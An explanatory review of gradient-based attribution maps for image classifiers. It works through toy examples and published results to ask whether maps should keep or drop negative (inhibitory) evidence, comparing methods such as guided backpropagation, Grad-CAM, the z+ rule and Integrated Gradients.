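# Positive and Negative Evidence in Gradient-Based Attribution Maps for Image Classifiers

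## What positive and negative mean in an attribution map

An attribution map is an image-sized array that scores each pixel or region of a picture for its contribution to one output of a neural network. Researchers use these maps to find out what an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl", relied on when it labelled a particular picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map with high scores on the snow would reveal this.

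Part of a picture can also count against a class. Stripes that raise the score for "zebra" make an excitatory contribution, while a saddle that lowers it makes an inhibitory one. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, which colors features red if they raise the output being explained and blue if they lower it. Several of the best-known methods never mark features as inhibitory, so their maps contain no blue.

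The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses "saliency map" for both signed and unsigned maps. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) more usefully distinguishes attribution maps, which have signs, from saliency maps, which show only how strong an influence is. Taking absolute values turns an attribution map into a saliency map, and the signs cannot be recovered from the result.

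### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant (the bias term), and applies an activation function to the result. The function that matters most here is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. With three layers the whole network is

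f(x) = W³·ReLU(W²·ReLU(W¹x + b¹) + b²) + b³,

where each W holds a layer's weights and each b its biases. Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture, fit the same formula.

The last layer produces one number for each class c, the logit s_c. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, where the probability of class c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j. A map explains the score of one class, the target class, and that score is usually the logit. Differentiating the probability works poorly because it barely changes with the pixels once the network is nearly certain. Grabska-Barwińska traces the switch to logits to 2014, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still defines the explained output as the logit.

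The gradient of the logit gives, for each input value, the rate at which the logit changes when that value increases slightly and all others stay fixed. Software computes all these rates in one backward pass from the logit to the pixels, multiplying by the weights along the way. At each ReLU, the signal passes through only if the unit's output was above zero for this image.

### A weight, a gradient and a contribution

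Take a toy network with three inputs and the score

s = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1.5·ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₃)

at the input x = (3, 2, −1). The score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5. The third input may look odd, since a pixel cannot be darker than black, but many image pipelines subtract an average colour before the network sees the picture. A pixel darker than the average then has a negative value, and x₃ is such a pixel.

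This network has two negative weights, the −1.5 on the second unit and the −1 in front of x₃. Weights are the same for every picture, so a negative weight alone cannot show that anything in this picture lowers the score. If x₂ were −2, for example, its ReLU would return zero and the −1.5 would have no effect on the score. An input that passes through two negative weights in a row has a positive influence.

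The gradient at this input is (2, −1.5, −2). The negative entries mean that brightening x₂ or x₃ slightly would lower the score. A common estimate of what each pixel contributes to the current score is gradient × input, the gradient at each pixel multiplied by the pixel's value. Here it gives (6, −3, 2). Although x₃ has a negative gradient, it is dark and its value is negative, so it adds 2 to the score. Only x₂ makes an inhibitory contribution. Removing the inputs one at a time confirms this. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 5 to 8, and setting x₃ to zero lowers it from 5 to 3.

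Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), is the amount each additional dollar would add to the final capital, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying the gradient by the amounts invested gives 105,000 and 10,000 dollars (the paper misprints the latter as 1,000), so most of the final capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, and they argue that people who want an explanation usually want the global one.

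People still confuse the gradient with the gradient times the input. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of networks that find blood vessels in medical scans, computes the signed gradient, calls it saliency, and interprets a negative value as a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) that lowers the "vessel" logit. That interpretation is right for x₂ and backwards for x₃. When every input value is zero or above, the confusion doesn't reverse the sign, because the gradient and the product never have opposite signs. They can have opposite signs if a pipeline subtracts a mean, since this can make some input values negative.

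The table sets out the example, with the maps that a reader might get to see.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 3 | 2 | −1 | |
| Gradient | 2 | −1.5 | −2 | |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Absolute gradient | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Absolute gradient × input | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient, positive part only | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gradient × input, positive part only | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
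| Score with this input set to zero | −1 | 8 | 3 | |

The absolute gradient, the original saliency map of 2014, shows three inputs of roughly equal strength, so anyone who reads brightness as support will count x₂ as a third input in favor of the class. Ancona and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it cannot separate positive from negative evidence. The absolute value of gradient × input has the same problem. It ranks x₂ above x₃, so the only input that counts against the class appears to be the second most important.

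The positive-only map makes a different error by giving x₂ a zero, the same value it gives a pixel that the network ignores. Its entries sum to 8, the score the network would have produced without x₂, so in effect it explains an image in which x₂ is missing. Dropping negative gradients instead of negative products also removes x₃, even though x₃ supports the class.

Combining colour channels causes a less obvious loss of information, even in signed maps. To get one number per pixel, Grabska-Barwińska follows the common practice of adding the products for red, green and blue, so a pixel with +4 in one channel and −4 in another looks inert. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) avoid this cancellation across the many channels of hidden layers by summing the positive and negative terms separately. They draw excitatory regions in red,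 inhibitory regions in blue, and regions with both in green.

### Why the contributions add up, and what bias terms do

The products in the example sum to exactly 5, the network's output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the products sum to the output in every ReLU network without bias terms. If the whole input is multiplied by a positive number k, every weighted sum in the first layer is also multiplied by k. ReLU preserves this factor because max(0, kz) = k·max(0, z), and the same happens in each later layer, so f(kx) = k·f(x). For instance, doubling the example's input to (6, 4, −2) gives 12 − 6 + 4 = 10. Differentiating both sides of f(kx) = k·f(x) with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives the gradient times the input, summed over all inputs, on the left and f(x) on the right.

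Researchers call this property completeness. A complete map needs negative entries whenever the positive ones add up to more than the score, so removing the negative entries makes the total too high.

The simplest real case is a linear classifier of handwritten digits that Grabska-Barwińska trained without biases. Its gradient for a class is that class's weights, so it is the same for every image, but the product of gradient and pixel value varies with the image. Nearly all the digit's pixels had positive products for class 3 in an image of a 3, and most had negative products for class 1 in an image of a 6. A bias-free ReLU network works the same way for any one image, because once the image has determined which units are active, each class score is a weighted sum of pixels.

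Most networks have biases, though. If the second unit of the example has a bias of −1, its term becomes −1.5·ReLU(x₂ − 1). The gradient and the products don't change, so the products still sum to 5, but the score is now 6 − 1.5 + 2 = 6.5. The missing 1.5 is the bias's contribution, which is its gradient, −1.5, times its value, −1. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding such a term for every bias always makes the total equal the score exactly. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) shows how each bias reaches the output in a network with three hidden layers, passing through the units that are active after it and being multiplied by the weights along the way.

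The bias also makes the product for x₂ alone misleading. Setting x₂ to zero now raises the score from 6.5 to 8, a change of 1.5, but gradient × input predicts a change of 3. Integrated Gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gives the correct value in this case. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is a reference input, often a black picture for images. With a baseline of zero, the gradient for x₂ is 0 on the first half of the line and −1.5 on the second. The average is −0.75, and multiplying it by the value 2 gives −1.5, which matches the actual effect of x₂ on the score.

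*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) measured how much this matters in full-size networks, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper proves that the two methods coincide, for a zero baseline, in networks of this kind without biases. In ordinary versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, three standard classifiers of the time, the two maps differed by 79.0, 97.8 and 93.8 per cent on average. In versions trained without biases, they differed by 1.2, 0.4 and 0.0 per cent. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose true class is among the network's five best guesses, by between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. So a gradient × input map of an ordinary network from that period is a rather loose estimate of contribution, though training without biases would largely have avoided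 this.

Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages stored from training, also acts as a bias because it subtracts a stored average. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Grabska-Barwińska saw the effect in a pretrained ResNet-50, a network already trained on a large dataset and left unchanged. For a photograph of a gazelle, the class score was 18.3. When she multiplied activations by their gradients layer by layer, the totals were far from 18.3, and at many layers they were negative, with large parts of the map turned blue. After she removed the biases and retrained the network, every layer's total equalled the new class score, 20.2.

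Grabska-Barwińska hypothesizes that signs flip because biases let a network represent a feature with a hidden unit that decreases as the feature increases. For example, 10 − ReLU(10 − x) equals x for x between 0 and 10. At x = 3, the hidden unit has the value 7 and a gradient of −1, so it contributes −7, and the bias supplies the other 10. The input supports the output by 3, but the hidden unit that carries it appears strongly inhibitory. Grabska-Barwińska found that the signed maps of the bias-free ResNet-50 were more accurate but the unsigned ones hardly improved, and she concluded that completeness is not essential for a good explanation. That seems fair for saliency maps, but her result suggests that completeness does matter for maps whose signs people are meant to read.

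Later work on hidden layers is consistent with this. Hamblin and colleagues computed the sum of gradient × activation for 20 randomly chosen logits over the ImageNet validation images in several models. At most layers, the sum correlated almost perfectly with the logit. The correlation was drastically lower at the pixels, and batch normalisation also disrupted it. Signed contributions are therefore better justified in the middle layers of some networks than at the pixels, where most people want their map.

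The sign of a pixel's attribution can flip even when the network's behavior stays the same. Suppose the third input is stored on a scale that runs 2 higher, so that −1 becomes 1, and the unit is changed to ReLU(2 − x₃) to compensate. The score is still 5 and the gradient is still −2, but gradient × input has gone from +2 to −2, and a new bias contribution of +4 makes up the difference. *Saliency Maps* describes a similar experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues shifted all input images by a constant and adjusted the first layer's bias; predictions and gradients stayed the same, but the explanations changed. "Inhibitory" therefore always means inhibitory relative to some reference, and gradient × input implicitly uses whatever zero represents in the input encoding. Sarpong and Commey list the reference as one of five choices behind attribution methods, and hold that no method is free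 of such assumptions.

Interaction between inputs adds a further difficulty, which does not appear in the toy network because each input has its own unit. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 2), the output is 1 and the products are 3 and −2, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the unit switches off. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels unless the model behaves linearly.

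The identity itself still holds. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) restates it for ReLU networks as a matrix with one row per class, one column per input value and a last column for the combined biases. Each row sums exactly to that class's logit. He studies the matrix on pretrained ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. He does not claim that the entries are good attributions, and he is right to be cautious, because entries can sum to the logit without correctly measuring what each pixel does.

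### Where inhibition can go missing

Do commonly used attribution maps systematically favour excitation, and if so, which step causes this? At least some classifiers have inhibition that such maps could miss. In *Seeing Why* (2026), for instance, deleting the pixels with the most negative evidence for the true class raised an optical classifier's accuracy from 73.0 to 97.3 per cent.

An attribution map may show little negative evidence for several reasons. The most obvious possible cause is dropping signs, either in the final display or during the backward pass; Wang and colleagues note that two popular backward rules cannot identify negative influence at all. A less obvious one is that when inhibition pushes a ReLU unit's input below zero, the unit passes no gradient, so the map doesn't show the responsible pixels' effect on that unit. The choice of output may also matter, because a single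 logit leaves out the evidence for rival classes, which also lowers the target class's probability. Finally, researchers tend to explain images that strongly activate a class or unit, and inhibition may play little part in those images.

Researchers disagree about how to treat negative contributions. Grad-CAM, a method that maps a network's last convolutional layer, sets negative values to zero. According to *Saliency Maps*, the rationale is that only the parts that support the selected class are of interest. One argument for keeping negative contributions in the map comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, whose completeness requirement is met only if they are included in the sum. Others would measure evidence relative to rival classes, because under a softmax, features of a cat lower the score for "dog", as an example in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic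 methods* (2022) illustrates. Hamblin and colleagues find the standard tools poorly suited to studying inhibition. They instead use images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, where the feature would wrongly activate without its negative weights.

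## The case for showing only positive evidence

People who ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "greyhound" usually want to know which part of the picture the network took for a greyhound. Supporters of positive-only maps think a map should show only that. Including the pixels that counted against "greyhound" would add a second pattern to interpret, which may have more to do with other objects in the picture than with the dog. Supporters also claim that the sign of a pixel's gradient is a poor guide to whether the pixel supports the class, because the sign depends on colour and lighting. They also claim that maps without negative values are cleaner and locate objects better.

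Huang and Liu (2024) collect the reasons behind several of these methods in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*. The argument for guided backpropagation was that negative gradients come from neurons that the target class doesn't activate, and the argument for Grad-CAM was that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. In both arguments, the negative values relate to something other than the object the user asked about.

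Positive evidence alone is enough for some purposes. Someone who only needs to find a dog in an image, for example, loses little by discarding the evidence against it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026) reviews 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods. Many of these papers use the maps as rough labels for training a second network to outline objects.

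### Dark balls on bright backgrounds

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) make the argument about colour in *SmoothGrad*. A good classifier recognises a ball whether it is white or black. Brightening a white ball on a dark background increases the contrast and tends to raise the "ball" score, so its pixels have positive gradients. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background reduces the contrast and tends to lower the score, so its pixels have negative gradients even though they are equally good evidence for "ball".

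A two-pixel network shows the effect. Let b be the brightness of the ball, g that of the background, and let the score be their contrast,

s = ReLU(b − g) + ReLU(g − b).

A white ball with b = 0.9 and g = 0.2 and a dark ball with b = 0.2 and g = 0.9 both score 0.7, but their gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Taking absolute values gives (1, 1) for both, which at least treats the two balls alike.

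Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They made an exception for MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white, where a positive gradient does indicate support for the class. They therefore advised choosing based on the data.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value does not solve the problem. For the dark ball, gradient × input gives −0.2 for the ball and +0.9 for the background, so the ball appears to be evidence against the class "ball". Smilkov and colleagues point out that a ball with a pixel value of zero would never show up in such a map.

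A suitable baseline solves this problem, though. If the baseline is a plain image in the background's colour, the dark ball differs from it by −0.7, and multiplying by the gradient of −1 gives +0.7. The white ball differs by +0.7 and has a gradient of 1, which also gives +0.7. Both balls then support the class by the full amount of the score. The argument is therefore a good reason not to read the sign of a raw gradient as "for" or "against", but it doesn't show that contributions lack a meaningful sign. Absolute values also treat the two balls alike, but they treat the zebra's stripes and its saddle alike too.

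### Where each method loses the negative part

The original saliency map, from Simonyan and colleagues, includes all negative weights when computing the gradient and takes absolute values only at the pixels, so an inhibitory pixel keeps its magnitude.

Other methods set negative values to zero, which discards their magnitude as well as their sign. How a method handles negative values can change which regions look important. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) gives the example of one location with contributions of 1 and −1 on two channels and another with 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the signed values ranks the second location higher, by 0.8 to 0. Adding absolute values ranks the first higher, by 2 to 0.8, and so does adding only the positive values, by 1 to 0.8.

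Deconvolution and guided backpropagation intervene at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Take the toy network from before,

s = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1.5·ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₃),

at the input (3, 2, −1). The backward pass brings the signals 2, −1.5 and 2 to the three hidden units. Both methods replace the −1.5 with zero, and the map becomes (2, 0, −2). The remaining minus sign at x₃ comes from the −1 in front of x₃, which enters the calculation after the last clamp. A guided backpropagation map can therefore contain negative pixels even though the method has removed every inhibitory signal at the hidden units. The two methods differ only at units that are off. Deconvolution sends a positive signal through a unit whose output is zero for this image, whereas guided backpropagation blocks it.

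Clamping inside the network can also remove evidence in favour of the class. In the earlier example of 10 − ReLU(10 − x), guided backpropagation sets the hidden unit's negative signal to zero and so gives x a score of zero, although x supports the output. If networks store features in this inverted form, as Grabska-Barwińska suspects, such rules will miss some of the evidence the network used to identify the object.

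Grad-CAM waits until the end. It starts from the feature maps A^k of a late layer, where A^k holds the values of channel k at each position, and computes

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k),

where α_k is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k, averaged over all positions. The weights α_k can be negative. Suppose two channels have weights of 2 and −1.5. At a position where their values are 3 and 2, the sum is 6 − 3 = 3, and Grad-CAM shows 3. At a position where the values are 0 and 2, the sum is −3, and Grad-CAM shows zero. Inhibition thus still dims the map wherever it overlaps with stronger excitation, and it disappears only where it wins.

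Grad-CAM++, a 2018 successor to Grad-CAM, sets negative derivatives to zero before computing the channel weights. If the second channel's derivatives are negative everywhere, its weight is zero and it no longer lowers any value in the map. The first position would then show 6 instead of 3, ignoring the method's extra position weights. LayerCAM also uses only positive gradients but applies them position by position, which, as Eshghi and colleagues explain, lets it collect finer detail from earlier layers.

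The z⁺ rule belongs to deep Taylor decomposition, a method that Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. It starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer. At each unit it divides the unit's share of the score among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

R_i = R · max(0, z_i) / Σ_j max(0, z_j),

where R is the amount to divide and z_i is the contribution of input i. In the toy network the contributions are (6, −3, 2) and the total is 5. The positive contributions add up to 8, so the first input gets 6/8 of 5 and the third gets 2/8 of 5. The result is (3.75, 0, 1.25).

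Montavon and colleagues derived these shares by reducing a unit's supporting inputs until its output reached zero. The opposing inputs stay fixed, so they get no share. Here the output reaches zero when the supporting contributions shrink to 3/8 of their size, because 3/8 of their total of 8 cancels the −3. Each supporting input's share is the amount it loses, which is 5/8 of 6, or 3.75, for the first and 5/8 of 2, or 1.25, for the second.

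The z⁺ map has no negative entries and sums exactly to the score. Clamping gradient × input gave a total of 8, which was too high, so the z⁺ rule scales the positive entries down. But the scaled entries no longer match each input's effect on the score. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 6, but its entry is 3.75. If x₂ grew from 2 to 3, the score would fall to 3.5 and the map would become (2.625, 0, 0.875). A viewer would see the supporting inputs' entries shrink but couldn't tell from the map that x₂ was responsible. The related αβ rule can keep a weighted negative part.

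Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2016, uses the same proportions but treats them as probabilities. It starts at the output and, at each layer, picks an input with probability proportional to its positive contribution. The map shows how often this process ends at each location. For the toy network, the map is (0.75, 0, 0.25). Because the probabilities sum to one, the map lacks even the fading seen with the z⁺ rule.

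Chefer and colleagues applied a positive clamp to transformers in 2021. A transformer splits the image into patches and passes information between them through several attention heads, each with a table of weights for how much each patch draws on each other patch. Their method multiplies each head's relevance scores by the gradients of its attention weights, sets negative products to zero, and then averages over the heads. Products of 4 and −4 from two heads therefore average to 2 instead of 0. The method then multiplies the averaged tables across the layers, and since none of them contains a negative entry, no negative value can appear later.

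| Method | Step that affects the negative part | What remains of an inhibitory contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | Takes absolute values at the pixels | Its strength, without the sign |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Set negative signals to zero at every ReLU | Nothing |
| Grad-CAM | Sets negative totals to zero in the final map | A dimmer spot where stronger positive evidence overlaps |
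| Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM | Set negative derivatives to zero before summing channels | Nothing |
| z⁺ rule | Ignores negative contributions at every layer | A smaller total for the other inputs to share |
| Excitation Backprop | Ignores negative contributions at every layer | Nothing |
| Chefer and colleagues | Sets negative products to zero in each attention head | Nothing |

### Do these maps locate objects better?

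Kim and colleagues tested a dozen established attribution methods on 752 ImageNet pictures with object outlines, using VGG16 and ResNet-50. One of their measures, the pointing game, counts how often the highest point of the map lies on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels. Another, attribution localisation, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the object.

On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation hit the object in 87.1 per cent of pictures and the plain gradient in 65.4 per cent. Guided backpropagation also put 49.8 per cent of its positive attribution on the object, against 37.0 per cent for the plain gradient. The ordering was the same on VGG16. The z⁺ rule beat the plain gradient on VGG16, but on ResNet-50 it hit the object in only 54.3 per cent of pictures.

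The same study also measured fidelity, one test of whether a map agrees with what changes the network's output. The test repeatedly sets a random 200 pixels to zero and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in the logit. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, with 0.022 against 0.093 on VGG16 and 0.022 against 0.063 on ResNet-50. Two signed maps, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, had slightly negative correlations on both networks. All of these values are low, which isn't surprising when the test changes 200 pixels out of about 50,000, so they are weak evidence for either side.

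Kim and colleagues' own method provides a more direct test of clamping. It treats all the channel values at one position as a single vector and splits that vector into the parts that came from each position in the layer below. Each part's share depends on how far it points in the same direction as the whole vector. The shares sum to one, and multiplying them layer by layer leads back to the pixels. To weight each position in the last layer for the target class, Kim and colleagues compute a Grad-CAM-style score for every class, subtract the average over all classes, and set negative results to zero. They compared this weighting with two simpler versions.

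| Weight at the last layer | VGG16: localisation | VGG16: pointing game | VGG16: fidelity | ResNet-50: localisation | ResNet-50: pointing game | ResNet-50: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw class score | 0.490 | 0.906 | 0.068 | 0.507 | 0.918 | 0.075 |
| Class mean subtracted, signs kept | 0.404 | 0.920 | 0.071 | 0.439 | 0.958 | 0.078 |
| Class mean subtracted, negatives set to zero | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.069 | 0.576 | 0.953 | 0.082 |

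Clamping raised localisation from 0.404 to 0.561 on VGG16 and from 0.439 to 0.576 on ResNet-50. Fidelity hardly changed, falling by 0.002 on one network and rising by 0.004 on the other. The clamp made the maps concentrate on the object, with little sign that it made them better or worse at predicting what the network does. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the signed map showed the rival animal as counter-evidence, and the clamp removed it. This helps someone who wants to find the cat, but it removes the most useful part of the map for someone who wants to know why the network did not clearly favour either animal.

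The clamp was applied before the weights reached the pixels, so these results support clamping at that early step but give no reason to hide negative pixels in a finished map. Setting those pixels to zero would change neither localisation score, since one measure uses only the highest point and the other adds up only positive attribution. The gain must therefore come from what negative weights do further down. One likely cause is that a part that points away from the whole vector gets a negative share, and a negative weight multiplied by a negative share produces a positive pixel. Clamping the weights removes such pixels, some of which may lie off the object.

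A good localisation score shows that the map's positive values fall on the labelled object. It does not show that the network relied on the object unless we already know that it did. If a network told wolves from huskies by the snow, a correct map of it would do badly in the pointing game, while a misleading map that outlined the animal would do well. Eshghi and colleagues therefore treat localisation and faithfulness as separate properties that need separate tests. An outline of the object also cannot distinguish the parts that raise the class score from those that lower it, because both lie inside the outline.

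When there is good reason to think a classifier uses the object, a localisation score still indicates how noisy a map is. A map that scatters high values over the wall behind the dog is probably a bad map of a network that recognises dogs. But a method that mostly traces edges can also produce a clean outline, so researchers have separately tested whether such maps depend on the model. Smilkov and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in 2017, when guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps in their comparison but seemed the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same picture.

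### Keeping the strength and dropping the sign

Huang and Liu favor absolute values, arguing that a large gradient marks an important pixel whatever its sign. Their method, Guided AbsoluteGrad, computes gradients for several noisy copies of the image and takes their absolute values before averaging them. SmoothGrad also uses noisy copies, but it averages the gradients before any absolute value is taken. If a pixel's gradient is 2 in one copy and −2 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and Guided AbsoluteGrad gives it 2.

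The method then filters pixels by the variance of their gradient across the copies. Pixels above a chosen percentile of variance (the 85th in the main experiments) keep their full value, and the method multiplies the others by their variance. The method assumes that noise in the image makes an important pixel's gradient vary widely.

Huang and Liu tested this on 3,976 ImageNet pictures with a pretrained ResNet-50, and on skin lesions and scenes with two other networks. Their own metric, RCAP, restores the highest-scoring pixels to a black image in steps. At each step it multiplies the probability of the target class by the restored pixels' share of the map's total. On ImageNet, Guided AbsoluteGrad scored 0.438, compared with 0.107 for SmoothGrad, 0.172 for guided backpropagation and 0.406 for Grad-CAM.

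Guided AbsoluteGrad had mixed results on the more common tests. The insertion test restores the highest-scoring pixels first and records how fast the class probability recovers. Guided AbsoluteGrad scored 0.682, better than guided backpropagation (0.650) and SmoothGrad (0.605). The deletion test removes those pixels first, and lower scores are better. Guided AbsoluteGrad scored 0.104, worse than SmoothGrad (0.078) and guided backpropagation (0.074).

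A second experiment is more useful here because it changes only the treatment of signs. Huang and Liu modified five existing methods to use only positive gradients, only negative gradients, or absolute gradients. The table gives the average score on the ImageNet pictures relative to the unmodified methods, so 1.00 means no change.

| Version | RCAP (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
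|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gradients only | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Negative gradients only | 1.34 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Absolute gradients | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Variance filter, signs unchanged | 2.62 | 0.96 | 1.13 |

Using only positive gradients improved results on both common tests, which supports the positive-only view. Yet maps made only of negative gradients were just 2 per cent worse at insertion than the originals. If negative gradients mostly marked the sofa, restoring those pixels first should have made insertion scores much worse. Many negative gradients probably lie on the object, as the dark-ball argument predicts. This favours taking absolute values over discarding negative gradients, which will remove parts of dark objects from the map.

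The variance filter alone did better than absolute values on all three measures, so much of Guided AbsoluteGrad's advantage has nothing to do with signs. The large gains on RCAP may also come partly from the metric, which uses maps scaled from 0 to 1. If that scaling puts the most negative value at 0, a pixel with no influence falls in the middle of the range and counts as noise, so any version without signs would gain from the scaling alone. On the skin lesions, where the signed versions were less far behind, neither positive-only nor absolute gradients raised RCAP.

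### Following strongly excited paths

Recent work also favors excitation without removing negative values. In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) objects to the all-or-nothing gate of each ReLU in the backward pass. The gate passes the full gradient whether a unit's input z is 0.01 or 10, but blocks it at −0.01. Satkiewicz suspects that this makes gradients noisy, because tiny changes in the image flip the gates of weakly active units.

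His remedy leaves the forward pass alone and replaces the gate in the backward pass with

Φ(z / τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. With the paper's value of τ = 0.6, a unit with z = 3 passes practically the whole signal, one with z = 0.3 passes 69 per cent, and one with z = −0.3 still passes 31 per cent. Satkiewicz first called the result an excitation pullback and in a later version a semantic pullback.

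The effect builds up over layers because the signal along a path is multiplied by every gate on it. A path through three units at z = 3 keeps nearly all of its signal, while one through three units at z = 0.3 keeps about a third. Strongly excited paths therefore dominate the map, but their weights can still be negative. In the toy network, the hidden units have inputs of 3, 2 and 1, and the softened gradient is about (2, −1.5, −1.9), with the inhibitory x₂ remaining in full.

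Satkiewicz compared softened and ordinary gradients on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using pretrained ResNet-50, VGG and PVT (a vision transformer). The main faithfulness measure was infidelity, the squared error in using the map to predict how much the class score changes when patches of the picture are replaced with noise. Lower values are better. Faithfulness correlation measures whether patches with stronger attributions cause larger changes in the score. Focus uses mosaics of several pictures and measures how much of the attribution lands on the pictures that show the target class.

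| Network | Backward pass | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary gradient | 83.3 | 0.241 | 0.634 |
| ResNet-50 | Softened gates | 6.0 | 0.389 | 0.746 |
| VGG | Ordinary gradient | 100.1 | 0.457 | 0.544 |
| VGG | Softened gates | 16.3 | 0.606 | 0.614 |
| PVT | Ordinary gradient | 8.9 | 0.105 | 0.557 |
| PVT | Softened gates | 6.3 | 0.119 | 0.617 |

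Satkiewicz made the same replacement in three further procedures, including SmoothGrad and a version that changes the picture in five steps to raise the class score. Across all networks and measures, 46 of 60 comparisons favoured the softened gates, 7 went against them and 7 were inconclusive. The gains were less consistent on the transformer, PVT, where results got worse in 5 of 20 comparisons. PVT lacks the hard ReLU gates the method was designed for, and there the method mainly blocks the gradient through the calculation of the attention weights.

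The five-step version had the lowest infidelity on all three networks, but its maps for different classes were more alike. On ResNet-50, the correlation between the map for the true class and the map for a random one was 0.212, compared with 0.002 when the steps followed ordinary gradients. Satkiewicz thinks the classes may share visual features, which is plausible but untested.

These are the best faithfulness results among the methods that favour excitation, and they come from maps that keep their negative values. Keeping those values probably helped, because infidelity compares the change a map predicts with the actual change, and a map that gives an inhibitory patch a zero or positive value predicts the wrong change. The experiments did not include guided backpropagation or any other positive-only rule, so they cannot show how much deleting the negative values would have reduced faithfulness.

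## The case for keeping negative contributions in the map

A network may give a photograph a "zebra" score of 5 because stripes add 8 points and a saddle subtracts 3. A map of the positive evidence alone would omit the saddle, so it could not explain why the score is 5 rather than 8. Some researchers therefore want a map to account for the whole score. Their case is strongest when the prediction was uncertain or wrong, because the user then wants to know what lowered the correct class's score.

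Ancona and colleagues rejected absolute gradients and also criticised deep Taylor decomposition, the source of the z⁺ rule, for assuming that inputs contain no negative evidence. To test this assumption, they set random groups of pixels or words to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of the group's signed attributions. They drew 100 groups of each size for about a thousand inputs per dataset. The correlation was close to one for at least some group sizes. They concluded that inputs can contain negative evidence and that signed maps can show it.

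That inference is indirect, since a few small negative entries would hardly affect a correlation. In a more direct test on a handwritten digit, removing the pixels with negative attributions raised the score. On Inception V3, a much larger classifier of photographs, the same methods predicted the sign poorly. The results therefore support the existence of negative evidence more strongly than the accuracy of any particular map of it.

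Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that deep Taylor decomposition gives each supporting input its own contribution plus a share of the opposing inputs' negative contributions. In the toy network with contributions (6, −3, 2), the z⁺ shares of 3.75 and 1.25 are thus 6 − 2.25 and 2 − 0.75. The two amounts subtracted add up to 3, the amount by which x₂ lowered the score.

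### Accounting for the change from a baseline

Integrated Gradients gives each input the amount

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x_i dt,

where x is the image, x̄ the baseline, and the integral is the average gradient between them as t runs from 0 to 1. The amounts always sum to f(x) − f(x̄).

Averaging matters when a unit has saturated, meaning that its output has stopped responding to its input. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, repeat an example from the original paper on Integrated Gradients:

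F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives x no credit, although x raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2, where it is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the input of 2 gives 1, which matches the increase in the output.

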